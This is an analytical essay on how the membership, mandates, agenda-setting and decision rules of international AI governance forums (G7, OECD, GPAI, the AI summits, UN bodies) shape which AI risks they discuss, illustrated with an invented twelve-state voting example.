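# How the choice between UN bodies and exclusive clubs shapes which AI risks governments discuss

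## The forums where governments discuss AI risk, and who belongs to them

No single international organisation is responsible for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments discuss AI and its dangers both in older bodies that have added it to their work and in new ones created for the purpose. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) traces both developments up to mid-2025. A government with a concern about AI can raise it with the other members of the Group of Seven (G7), at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), at one of the international AI summits, or at the United Nations (UN). It has to choose, because each has its own participants and rules, and few foreign ministries can work seriously in all of them at once.

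France has used nearly the whole range of these forums. It hosted an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In June 2026 it brought the heads of leading AI companies to the G7 leaders' meeting at Évian (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Three months later, while it held the presidency of the UN Security Council, it called a ministerial meeting there on the risks of the most advanced models (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Most governments have far fewer options, because several of these forums admit only the states that their members or hosts have accepted.

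A forum's risk agenda is the set of AI harms its participants discuss and how they rank them by priority. Two forums can use the same words and still have different risk agendas. Global Partners Digital's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), a survey by a human rights organisation, found that "safety" at the first AI summit meant advanced systems escaping human control, while elsewhere it meant discrimination, surveillance and other harms already happening. Much of the disagreement between forums concerns frontier risk and the AI divide. Frontier risk is severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. The AI divide is the gap between countries in computing power, skills, data and the capacity to develop and govern AI. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing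 power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. Help for countries that lack these resources is called capacity-building.

### Clubs

A club is a forum whose existing members or host decide who may take part. A universal body is open to all UN member states on formally equal terms. The distinction depends on who controls entry, so even a large forum whose members are equals can be a club. One of the clubs described below has 46 member countries, all on an equal footing.

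The G7 is the smallest of these forums. Six industrial democracies founded it in 1975, and Canada joined the next year. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union (EU) also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. A new member would need the agreement of the existing ones, and the country holding the yearly presidency chooses which guests to invite. G7 leaders and ministers issue legally non-binding statements and voluntary codes, including the 2023 Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct for AI developers.

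The OECD is a treaty organisation with a large secretariat in Paris. It dates from 1961 and has 38 members, mostly rich democracies, which must all agree before another state can join. Its AI Principles of 2019 were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They are a recommendation, so they are not legally binding, and non-members may also adopt them.

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is attached to the OECD, though fourteen countries and the EU launched it in 2020 as a separate initiative. When the two joined forces in July 2024, OECD (2024) put the combined membership at 44 and invited developing and emerging economies to apply. Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since, as GPAI (2026) announced after a ministerial meeting in New Delhi. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a candidate must adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation,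 show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate qualified experts, and pay EUR 20,000 a year. Existing members then decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep a candidate out. The current members are all 38 OECD countries plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Senegal is the only African member, and China is not a member.

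The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, has produced the only binding treaty in this group. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that helped draft it may sign; any other state needs an invitation approved by the existing parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the EU and 20 states as signatories, including five states from outside the Council of Europe (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Signing does not yet bind anyone, because the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (Wahl,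 *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The database shows only one ratification, which the EU deposited in May 2026.

The AI summits have the loosest membership of all. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India followed in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The summits have no charter or permanent secretariat. Each host chooses the guests and the theme and drafts a declaration, which has no legal force and which governments can decline to sign. A host can therefore include countries that the exclusive clubs leave out. China, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, attended the Bletchley summit because the British government invited it. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also attended.

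### The United Nations bodies

The UN General Assembly is the clearest example of a universal body, with 193 member states that each have one vote. Its resolutions on AI are recommendations. In August 2025, it adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. This resolution created two institutions and limited both to non-military uses of AI.

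The first, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and other interested groups. Every member state may attend. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue cannot produce binding decisions and that its main product is a summary by the two co-chairs, which governments do not negotiate. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and will hold its second session in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

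The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so the Panel is not strictly a forum of governments. Governments still control its composition, because the General Assembly appoints members from a list the Secretary-General proposes. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel reports yearly to the Global Dialogue and does not prescribe policy.

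The Security Council fits neither category. It is a UN body with only 15 members, so it excludes most states as a club does, but it does not choose its own members. The UN Charter gives permanent seats and a veto to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. The Council is also the only body in this group whose decisions can bind every UN member. Its meeting on 23 September 2026 was a briefing, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems.

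| Forum | Participants | Who controls entry | Legal force | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 (1975) | 7 states and the EU | Members; the yearly host invites guests | None | Club |
| OECD (1961) | 38 states | Members, unanimously | AI Principles not binding | Club |
| GPAI (2020; joined with the OECD in 2024) | 46 states and the EU | Members, by consensus | None | Club |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | 20 states and the EU have signed | Open to Council of Europe members, the EU and drafting states; others by invitation | Binding on its parties once in force | Club |
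| AI summits (2023) | Different at each summit | The host | None | Club |
| UN General Assembly (1945) | 193 states | Open to every UN member | AI resolutions not binding | Universal body |
| Global Dialogue (2025) | All UN members, plus accredited groups | Open to every UN member | None | Universal body |
| Scientific Panel (2025) | 40 experts | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | None | Expert panel under a universal body |
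| UN Security Council (1945) | 15 states | UN Charter for five seats, General Assembly for ten | Can bind all UN members | Neither |

The table leaves out many initiatives. Global Partners Digital counted more than 50 active international initiatives on AI, nearly a quarter of them within the UN system. Many overlap; for example, OECD staff serve as GPAI's secretariat, and companies that follow the G7's code of conduct publish their reports through the OECD. Political scientists call this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no agreed ranking among them. A government that dislikes the discussion in one forum can therefore take the same subject to another, and no general rule obliges it to treat either one as authoritative.

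### How open is open?

The distinction between clubs and universal bodies is sharp on paper. In practice openness is a matter of degree on both sides of it.

Clubs can let outsiders in without giving up control. At Évian the French hosts included Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in the discussions, along with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, but these guests have no right to return the following year. GPAI goes further, because countries that join take part in decisions, including those on later applicants. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025) records a June 2025 session in which Abhishek Singh of the IT ministry of India, a founding member, said that the partnership needed to bring more countries of the Global South into decision-making. GPAI's stated aim is narrower. It seeks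 to expand "on the basis of shared values", which keeps a condition on membership.

In a universal body, the obstacles to taking part are mostly practical. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part in the Dialogue in Geneva, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from a civil society project, reports delegations from 163 countries. If that number is right, at least 30 members sent nobody. The founding resolution provides no budget for poorer countries' travel and only encourages donors to pay for it. Two other large UN meetings on digital technology, the AI for Good summit and the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, overlapped with the Dialogue in the same city, so a ministry that could send only one or two officials could not have followed all three.

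Formal equality still has some practical effect. The resolution reserves one of the two co-chair positions for a developing country, and the co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary. In 2026 they were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, neither of which is a G7 member. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets their selection as an effort to shift influence away from the Western states that usually dominate such meetings. But because the summary is not negotiated, the other delegations cannot amend it, and only two states at a time have this influence.

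### The count of seven and 118

The usual figures for how many countries take part in AI initiatives outside the UN come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. This group of experts was formed in October 2023 to make recommendations on the international governance of AI. It checked which countries were party to each of seven of these initiatives. Seven countries were party to all seven, 24 to between three and six, 44 to one or two, and 118 to none.

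The 118 states are unevenly spread across the UN's regional groups. They include 48 of the 54 states in the African Group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe. None are in the group made up of Western Europe and states such as Canada and Australia.

The Advisory Body's choice of sample matters a good deal here. Its seven items were the OECD AI Principles and the G20 AI principles (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024), a GPAI ministerial declaration (2022), a G7 ministers' statement (2023), and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits (2023 and 2024). A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the text or, presumably, joined the drafting group; membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough. The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on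 AI ethics, the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and regional initiatives such as those of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

The figure of seven is largely an artefact of this method. Because the sample includes a G7 statement, only G7 members could be party to everything in it. The figure adds only that all seven members had also joined the other six initiatives, which is unsurprising.

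The count of 118 countries that are party to none of the seven texts is more informative, because endorsing any one of them would have taken a country off the list. But the sample excludes UN texts. The General Assembly adopted its March 2024 resolution on AI unanimously, and including it would have reduced the count to about zero. The 118 countries were therefore left out of the clubs, but they may still have taken part in other international discussions of AI.

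Nobody appears to have repeated the count since September 2024, although the Advisory Body expected its analysis to be out of date "within months". GPAI's two newest members, Saudi Arabia and Malta, would not change the figure of 118, because Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20 and Malta's regional group had no states on the list. Adding the declarations of the Paris and New Delhi summits might well lower it, because a country comes off the list if it appears in even one text. *Governance Gaps* (2025), a later dataset from the Igarapé Institute, covers 734 AI laws, strategies, recommendations and voluntary commitments, most of them from single countries, so it does not update the count. It shows a similar imbalance, with 2% of the documents coming from Sub-Saharan Africa and about 40% from Europe and Central Asia, though the Global South's share rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024.

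The Advisory Body also argued that the absence of some regions from major initiatives shows in the agendas, which seldom include those regions' priorities: access to computing power, capacity-building, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. That may be right, but its evidence, a count of who signed each text, cannot establish it. The count does not show what the participants discussed before endorsing a text, or whether a larger membership would have changed that discussion.

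## How a forum's rules decide which risks are discussed

A forum's risk agenda is mostly set before there is a text to sign. A risk can drop out at any of five steps, which overlap in practice. A participant has to raise it (membership), the forum's mandate has to allow it (mandate), someone has to put it on the draft agenda (preparation), the participants have to accept it (decision rule), and the record has to mention it in a way that leads to more work (output). Political scientists have studied such steps for decades, often in settings such as small-town politics and school budgets.

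### Issues that never come up

Power affects which conflicts reach a decision as well as who wins them. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, Schattschneider (1957) argued that only a few of a modern society's billions of potential conflicts become significant, and that institutions do much of the selecting, just as the rules of football permit some kinds of violence and penalise others. He summarised this as "organization is the mobilization of bias". In his view, a conflict is unlikely to grow if the people involved have nowhere to pursue it and no public body can do anything about it.

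*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) turned this idea into a concept, nondecision-making, that researchers could look for in particular cases. Nondecision-making occurs when a community's dominant values, accepted procedures and power relations prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. It differs from deciding not to act, because the people in charge may never have to consider the matter. The paper's example was a small American town known in the research as Springdale. The school administrators there had serious complaints, but the town had a tradition of settling everything by unanimous vote, its leaders were mostly not professionals, and rural values prevailed. The administrators expected to lose, so they kept quiet, and the town's records would have shown no dispute.

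A decision that nobody took is hard to observe, but Bachrach and Baratz argued that the underlying grievance is observable, and so are the rules and values that suppress it. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions lumped together covert control by particular people and the general bias of a system, and that ordinary analysis of decisions could serve the same purpose. His distinction matters for AI forums because a host who strikes an item from a draft is doing something different from a minister who never thinks of proposing it. It also suggests that a risk's absence from an agenda is a sign of exclusion only if somebody wanted to discuss it, which they might have shown by raising it elsewhere.

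Unlike Springdale, international forums have rules that their members write deliberately. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal compare institutions on five features. Three directly affect agendas: membership (who belongs), scope (which issues the institution covers) and control (how it takes collective decisions). The other two are how centralised its tasks are and how flexible its arrangements are. They argue that states fight over these features because the design affects the results.

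If states design a forum to suit their aims, the effect of its rules is hard to measure. A forum may concentrate on frontier risk because its founders already cared about frontier risk, and the rules may have added little. But rules also outlive the circumstances that produced them. Koremenos and colleagues point out that Germany and Japan have never managed to reverse the decision of 1944–45 that left them without permanent seats on the Security Council.

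### Membership: whose concerns anyone voices

A forum discusses only those concerns of the people affected by a technology that its members are willing to raise. Koremenos and colleagues distinguish the number of actors with a stake in an issue from the membership of the institution that handles it. When the three members of the North American Free Trade Agreement took up a trade question, only those three had a voice, however many other countries the outcome affected. In AI, the gap between those with a stake and those with a voice is very wide, because a model released in one country can be in use almost everywhere within days.

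Founders can have good reasons to keep a forum small. Koremenos and colleagues expect membership to be more restrictive when members have strong incentives to cheat or when they are unsure of each other's intentions. In the second case, meeting a demanding entry requirement signals a state's intentions, because only a state that shares the group's goals will do what it takes to join. GPAI's requirement that candidates adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation seems to work partly this way. As a side effect, members have already agreed on much of what counts as an AI risk before they meet.

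Adding members brings more votes for particular topics, and it usually makes a group more varied. Koremenos and colleagues expect varied groups to link issues so that each side gets something it values. For example, rich countries that wanted environmental agreements have often had to include development and technology for the poorer countries whose cooperation they needed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. By the same logic, a universal body that takes up frontier risk is likely to discuss access to computing power as well. Koremenos and colleagues call these expectations conjectures and did not derive them formally.

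A forum's membership most clearly limits which risks it discusses when nobody in the room has experienced a particular harm. It also limits discussion when a state has a seat but cannot use it, a problem that *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) attributes partly to the number of separate forums. A state that cannot afford to send a delegation may have no more influence on the agenda than one that was not invited. A delegation that does attend may have no position on a subject that its ministries have not yet studied.

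### Mandate: what participants may raise

A forum's mandate determines which of its participants' concerns it can take up and which it must leave to other bodies. The Global Dialogue's mandate, for example, explicitly excludes military AI. A mandate can also limit what a forum may do about the subjects it discusses. The UN's Internet Governance Forum discusses a wide range of problems, but Cihon and colleagues observe that it has no mandate even to consolidate principles, let alone negotiate agreements. A government that wants binding rules therefore gains little by raising its concern there.

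A forum with a narrow mandate can also overlook harm caused by its own solutions. Cihon and colleagues give the example of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged these gases as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are also potent greenhouse gases, but climate change fell under another treaty, and the parties to the Protocol took decades to amend it to address the problem. An AI forum limited to security could make a similar mistake, for instance by recommending tight restrictions on access to models without considering how these would affect countries that depend on foreign technology.

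Negotiators may censor themselves even when their mandate allows them to discuss a topic. Cihon and colleagues describe a "chilling effect" around the World Trade Organization (WTO), in which negotiators of environmental treaties avoided using or even discussing trade measures because they feared conflict with WTO rules. Something similar happened in Springdale, although in the WTO case the pressure came from another institution.

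A mandate can be too wide, because each added issue takes time to negotiate, gives some participant another chance to hold up the whole agreement, and makes it more likely that failure on one subject will spread to the others. Koremenos and colleagues therefore expect states to widen a forum's scope only until the drawbacks of adding another issue match the benefits. Mandates for AI also tend to rest on vague words such as "safety" and "trustworthy", which leaves much of the choice of which risks to discuss to whoever prepares the meeting.

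### Preparation: who drafts the agenda

Even with a clear mandate, a forum usually has more admissible topics than time. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains why states that guard their independence still let a chair control the agenda. Without a chair, an agenda tends to become overcrowded or stay too undeveloped to negotiate. It can also become unstable when an issue has several dimensions, such as cost, security and fairness, because coalitions shift with the dimension under discussion and a majority can form against every proposal.

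Chairs typically decide the order and method of discussion, the format of the agenda, who may speak and how to summarise the results. Tallberg expects them to use these powers to benefit both the group and their own government. Some chairs have more power than others. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied chairs at the UN, link a chair's functions to the structure of the body. Even a chair with modest powers has some control. According to the UN guidance *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee*, a conference cannot start discussing an agenda item unless the chair permits it.

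The president of the UN Security Council can keep a matter off the agenda, which leaves the five permanent members nothing to veto. Columbia SIPA's *Bargaining in the UN Security Council* makes this point, though most accounts concentrate on the vetoes. The research it describes found that the preferences of elected members also affect which issues the Council discusses. France was able to call the Council's meeting on advanced AI in September 2026 at least partly because it held the presidency that month.

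Members can often add items that a chair has left off the agenda. No general rule of international law covers the adoption of agendas, according to an OECD legal opinion in the International Transport Forum's *Definition and approval process of the agendas* (2019). In many organisations the chair or secretariat draws up a provisional agenda, members may propose additions, and a majority of those present adopts the final version. The OECD's own rules follow this pattern, and its Secretary-General may propose items too. So although the OECD is a club, any single member can propose a new AI risk for discussion, and a majority must accept it. Guests at a summit have no such right unless the host grants it. *Designing international organizations for debate?* (Panke, Hohlstein and Polat, 2021) compares the rules of 114 international organisations and finds two broad approaches. Some organisations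 give members a strong say in setting the agenda, while others leave more room for debate once negotiations are under way, which does little to get a risk discussed if it was left off the draft agenda.

Whoever writes the draft has the most influence when everyone else can only accept or reject it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who proposes a public budget and wants it as large as possible. Voters can approve or reject the proposal. If they reject it, a fallback the official does not control takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget.

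Suppose, for example, that the deciding voter would ideally spend 100 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is 80, the voter will accept anything up to 120. If the fallback is zero, the voter will accept as much as 200, because rejection would mean no service at all. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the further the official making the proposal can move spending from the voter's ideal. If the fallback is 100 or more, the official cannot get approval for anything larger than the fallback.

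A summit host who circulates a nearly finished declaration shortly before the leaders arrive has some of this power. A guest government will sign a text whose priorities it does not share if it would rather have a flawed declaration than none, but a government that loses little by refusing has no reason to sign. The comparison is limited because Romer and Rosenthal's model covers a single vote in which the voters do not bargain with each other and the proposer knows exactly what they want, whereas diplomats usually have some chance to amend a draft.

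Companies and outside experts influence preparation through what they know. Tallberg counts privileged information, along with control of procedure, as a source of a chair's power. On frontier AI, developers hold much of the relevant information, and a ministry that cannot test a model itself relies on others to tell it which dangers are real. Cihon and colleagues warn that corporate influence can distort even a well-established body, and cite the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, see a related problem in technical standards bodies, where companies help write protections but have little commercial interest in making them strict. An agenda that relies on company briefings will probably cover the risks that companies measure, such as help with cyberattacks, better than the risks that come from the companies'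 own market power.

### Decision rule: how many states can stop an item

The draft now needs the participants' acceptance. For Koremenos and colleagues, control depends mainly on whether members have equal votes and whether a minority can block decisions. They expect each state to have less control as membership grows, and control to become more unequal where states contribute unequally, as with weighted voting in the International Monetary Fund.

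Under consensus, any participant can block an item, so a forum agrees only on what nobody objects to strongly enough to block. Vague wording is one way to reach agreement. Roberts and colleagues point out that all G20 members support fairness in AI, but the EU invokes it to restrict facial recognition, while China permits technology that recognises people's ethnicity in the name of social stability. They also found that disagreement within the G7 over what kind of international instruments to develop had limited its members to high-level measures. Consensus can also stop a proposal altogether. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but according to Cihon and colleagues, it failed at the G7 in 2019 and the negotiations then moved to the OECD.

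Majority voting lets a forum adopt contested items, but it leaves some states outvoted. That is a serious weakness where resolutions are not binding, because the outvoted states can ignore them. If those states include the countries where the leading AI companies are based, the majority has put a risk on the agenda without gaining any means of reducing it.

A chair's summary avoids both problems because no delegation has to agree to it. The Global Dialogue's main product is a summary by its co-chairs, so a single delegation cannot keep a risk out of it. But a government that never agreed to the summary can later treat it as the opinion of two ambassadors. The co-chairs can also leave out anything they consider marginal.

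A decision rule also affects how a meeting is prepared, because the people preparing it anticipate its outcome. Bachrach and Baratz discuss this as a "rule of anticipated reactions", a term they take from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will have a perfect record, but that record won't measure the president's power over Congress. Similarly, when every guest signs a declaration, the host may have persuaded them or may have removed everything controversial beforehand. Successive drafts would help to show which happened, but governments seldom publish them.

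### Output: what gets recorded and followed up

A meeting may produce only a text, or it may also produce a task for a secretariat, a budget, a deadline for a report or a place on the next agenda. Risks that get only a sentence in a declaration are easy to forget. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that, as of 2023, fewer than a quarter had worked with the organisation on the policy tools meant to put it into practice. The recommendation was not binding, so the others faced no consequences. More countries may have taken part since then.

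Whether discussion of a risk leads to further work depends largely on money. *Follow the Money*, which covers environmental agreements and intergovernmental science organisations, describes how a small group of delegates settles the budget while most participants focus on the headline items. If that group cannot agree, nobody pays the secretariat and the next meeting is not held. A risk may therefore have strong support in the main sessions and still drop off the agenda because no one funded the work on it.

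Regular reporting helps keep a subject under discussion. Koremenos and colleagues describe collecting information as the least intrusive task states can centralise, and give the example of the International Monetary Fund's published figures on its members' balance of payments. The Scientific Panel's yearly report could do something similar for the Global Dialogue, since delegates will receive new findings whether or not a government asks for them. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat to do this, so a new host can drop its predecessor's theme without persuading anyone.

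The record also shapes later bargaining, because negotiators who cannot agree on new wording often return to language their governments have already accepted. The earlier text then works like the fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's model, so a government has reason to fight over a phrase even when it has no immediate effect.

### An invented example with twelve states

Membership and the decision rule can change which topic a forum chooses, even when no state changes its mind. Suppose a forum of invented states, with invented preferences, must choose the main topic of its next meeting from three candidates: frontier risk, child safety and the AI divide.

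- Four "frontier states" rank frontier risk first, child safety second and the divide last.
- Two "child-safety states" rank child safety first, frontier risk second and the divide last.
- Six "divide states" rank the divide first, child safety second and frontier risk last.

In a points system, each state gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last.

| Who takes part, and how they choose | Frontier risk | Child safety | AI divide | Result |
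|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier and child-safety states only; points | 10 | 8 | 0 | Frontier risk |
| All twelve; points | 10 | 14 | 12 | Child safety |
| All twelve; first choices only | 4 | 2 | 6 | AI divide |
| All twelve; each state may veto its last choice | 6 vetoes | No vetoes | 6 vetoes | Child safety |

As a club of six, the forum ranks frontier risk first and gives the AI divide no points. When the divide states join, frontier risk keeps its ten points but falls to last place, and the newcomers still don't get their own first choice. Three of them would be enough to move child safety ahead of frontier risk, but putting the divide first would take nine, three more than the example contains. Opening a club can therefore displace the old members' priority with far fewer newcomers than it takes to put the newcomers' own priority first.

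The same twelve states choose the divide if they count only first choices. Under the veto rule, the frontier and child-safety states strike out the divide and the divide states strike out frontier risk. That leaves child safety, which only two of the twelve consider the most important topic. The forum settles on it because no state objects, but an observer who saw only the final agenda might conclude that it was the forum's highest priority.

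A chair can change the result again by choosing the order of votes. Suppose the twelve states vote on the topics two at a time, and the chair, who comes from a frontier state, breaks ties. The first vote, between child safety and the divide, ties six to six, and the chair eliminates child safety. The second, between the divide and frontier risk, also ties, and the chair picks frontier risk. Frontier risk wins even though eight of the twelve states prefer child safety to it.

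This works only if the other states vote naively. If the divide states anticipate the second vote, they will vote with the two child-safety states in the first, because the divide would later lose to frontier risk, the topic they like least. Child safety then wins the first vote by eight to four, even if the frontier states vote tactically for the divide, and beats frontier risk by the same margin in the second. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, voting theory commonly finds that whoever sets the agenda has almost dictatorial influence over sincere voters and much less over strategic ones. The paper adds that this influence grows again, even with strategic voters, when the theory allows for the more varied procedures that real legislatures use.

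The example leaves out most of what diplomats do, such as trading across issues. The frontier states could offer to pay for capacity-building in return for a session on frontier risk, which would put both subjects on the agenda, as Koremenos and colleagues would expect in a varied group. The rankings above are also fixed, whereas governments change their minds after a serious incident or after listening to one another. Finally, the points don't reflect how strong each state's preferences are, so a country that sees frontier risk as a threat to its survival counts no more than one with a mild preference.

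The twelve states also have equal power, unlike real states. If most of the leading AI developers were based in two of the frontier states, those two could refuse to share test results or stay away from the meeting, whatever the vote. The other ten could still discuss the dangers of advanced models, but without the governments best placed to address those dangers.

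## Risk agendas at the G7, the OECD and the AI summits

Membership alone does not determine a forum's risk agenda. The OECD, the G7 and the AI summits are all clubs in which the same rich democracies are prominent, but their agendas differ. The OECD has concentrated on bias, privacy and other threats to public trust. The G7 has shifted its focus from weapons to small businesses to children, and the summits have changed their main subject with almost every host.

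Published texts are an imperfect record of these agendas. Drafters may start with the risks that are easiest to agree on, so a risk's place in a list often matters less than whether anyone has to report on it later.

### The OECD: harm as a threat to trust

The OECD wrote its AI Principles more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. A group of over 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the final text that May. The current version of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD treats them as complementary, so their order is not a ranking.

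The text lists harms in two places. The preamble mentions economic shifts, competition, changes in the labour market, inequality, and effects on democracy, human rights, privacy and digital security. The principle on accountability has a shorter list: harmful bias, human rights (including safety, security and privacy), labour rights and intellectual property. Neither list includes weapons, and the text does not single out the most capable models.

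The preamble's reasoning is economic, as one would expect from the OECD. AI can raise productivity only if people and businesses use it, and they are unlikely to use systems they do not trust, so reducing harm helps AI to spread. The OECD also wants to preserve "economic incentives to innovate" and wants companies to compete on trustworthiness.

This reasoning works well for a biased recruitment tool, because employers and applicants may notice the bias and stop using the tool. It works less well for harms to people who never bought the product. For example, a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen might be popular with its customers until someone used it to make one.

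The other theme is interoperability, which means that different countries' rules are compatible enough for a company to follow them all without starting again in each market. The OECD strengthened its language on interoperability in 2024 because governments were producing so many separate AI policies. Its members trade heavily with one another, and a recommendation cannot impose a common law on them, so shared definitions are among the most useful things the organisation can offer. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. But on this agenda, mismatched regulation is a problem in itself, alongside the harms that regulation is supposed to prevent.

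The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the principles apply to generative AI. In May 2024 it added disinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, and environmental sustainability. It also called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". This clause is the closest the text comes to addressing loss of control, though it applies equally to a faulty recruitment tool and a frontier model. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* presents the 2024 changes as a response to general-purpose and generative AI, and reports that 47 jurisdictions endorse the principles.

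The AI divide gets little attention. The OECD's recommendation on AI encourages governments to share knowledge about AI, but it mentions developing countries only once, as partners in advancing principles that OECD members had already agreed on.

Follow-up is more regular at the OECD than at the G7 or the summits. A committee must report to the OECD's council by May 2029, within five years of the last revision, and at least every ten years after that. A working party on AI, set up in 2022, prepares practical guidance in the meantime. These arrangements make it hard for a new government or chair to drop the subject, but the reporting timetable is slow for a technology whose leading models change every few months.

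### The G7's Hiroshima list

The G7 started from the OECD's principles but produced a very different list of risks. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process during its 2023 presidency. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* of 30 October 2023, the leaders welcomed two voluntary documents. *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* is for organisations that develop or use the most advanced models. *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven actions for developers in more detail.

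The first action is to test systems throughout their development and use. Developers should pay attention to these risks "as appropriate":

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (often shortened to CBRN)
2. offensive cyber capabilities
3. threats to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
4. models that copy themselves or train other models
5. bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law
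6. threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
7. chain reactions that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity

Bias is first on the OECD's short list but fifth on the G7's list, after weapons and self-replication. Every G7 country was already an OECD member, so a change of members cannot explain the difference. The date probably explains part of it, because ChatGPT had made advanced models a political subject in the meantime. The G7's task probably explains part of it too, because the G7 was writing instructions for a small number of developers, whereas the OECD had written principles for everyone involved with AI.

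Those instructions mostly concern things a developer can examine in its own models. A company can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but it has no comparable test for mass unemployment or its own market power, and neither appears in the code. Environmental and climate impacts come up only under the eighth action, on research, while education and digital literacy come up only under the ninth.

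The G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring whether developers followed the code. This led to a reporting framework, run through the OECD, under which companies describe their own practices. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that 19 organisations submitted reports in April 2025 and 31 submitted reports under a revised version of the framework in October 2026. Because these are self-reports, the figures show how many organisations took part, not whether they followed the code.

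Under Canada's presidency, the G7 digital ministers (2025) built on the Hiroshima work with a toolkit to help organisations, especially smaller businesses, use AI responsibly. The main audience had shifted from companies that build advanced models to potential buyers, although the G7's membership had not changed.

### Évian: what the leaders signed and what they discussed

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and divided discussion of AI among several meetings. In Paris on 29 May, the G7 digital ministers (2026) agreed a declaration with four priorities: secure AI, wider adoption, the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector, and the safety of minors online. The passage on secure AI covers design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses and misuse, including for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but it does not mention loss of control. The ministers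 wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to all these risks and praised the revised Hiroshima reporting framework.

One member can narrow an agenda item without removing it, as happened in the negotiations on the environment. Two days before the meeting, French officials told reporters that the United States would not commit to tackling the technology sector's environmental impact and did not want to discuss regulating companies, according to *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech* (Herrero, 2026). The environment stayed on the agenda only as a question of energy consumption (CP24, 2026). The ministers' final declaration discusses reliable supply, efficient use and pressure on electricity grids, whereas the 2023 code had asked developers to manage "environmental and climate impacts".

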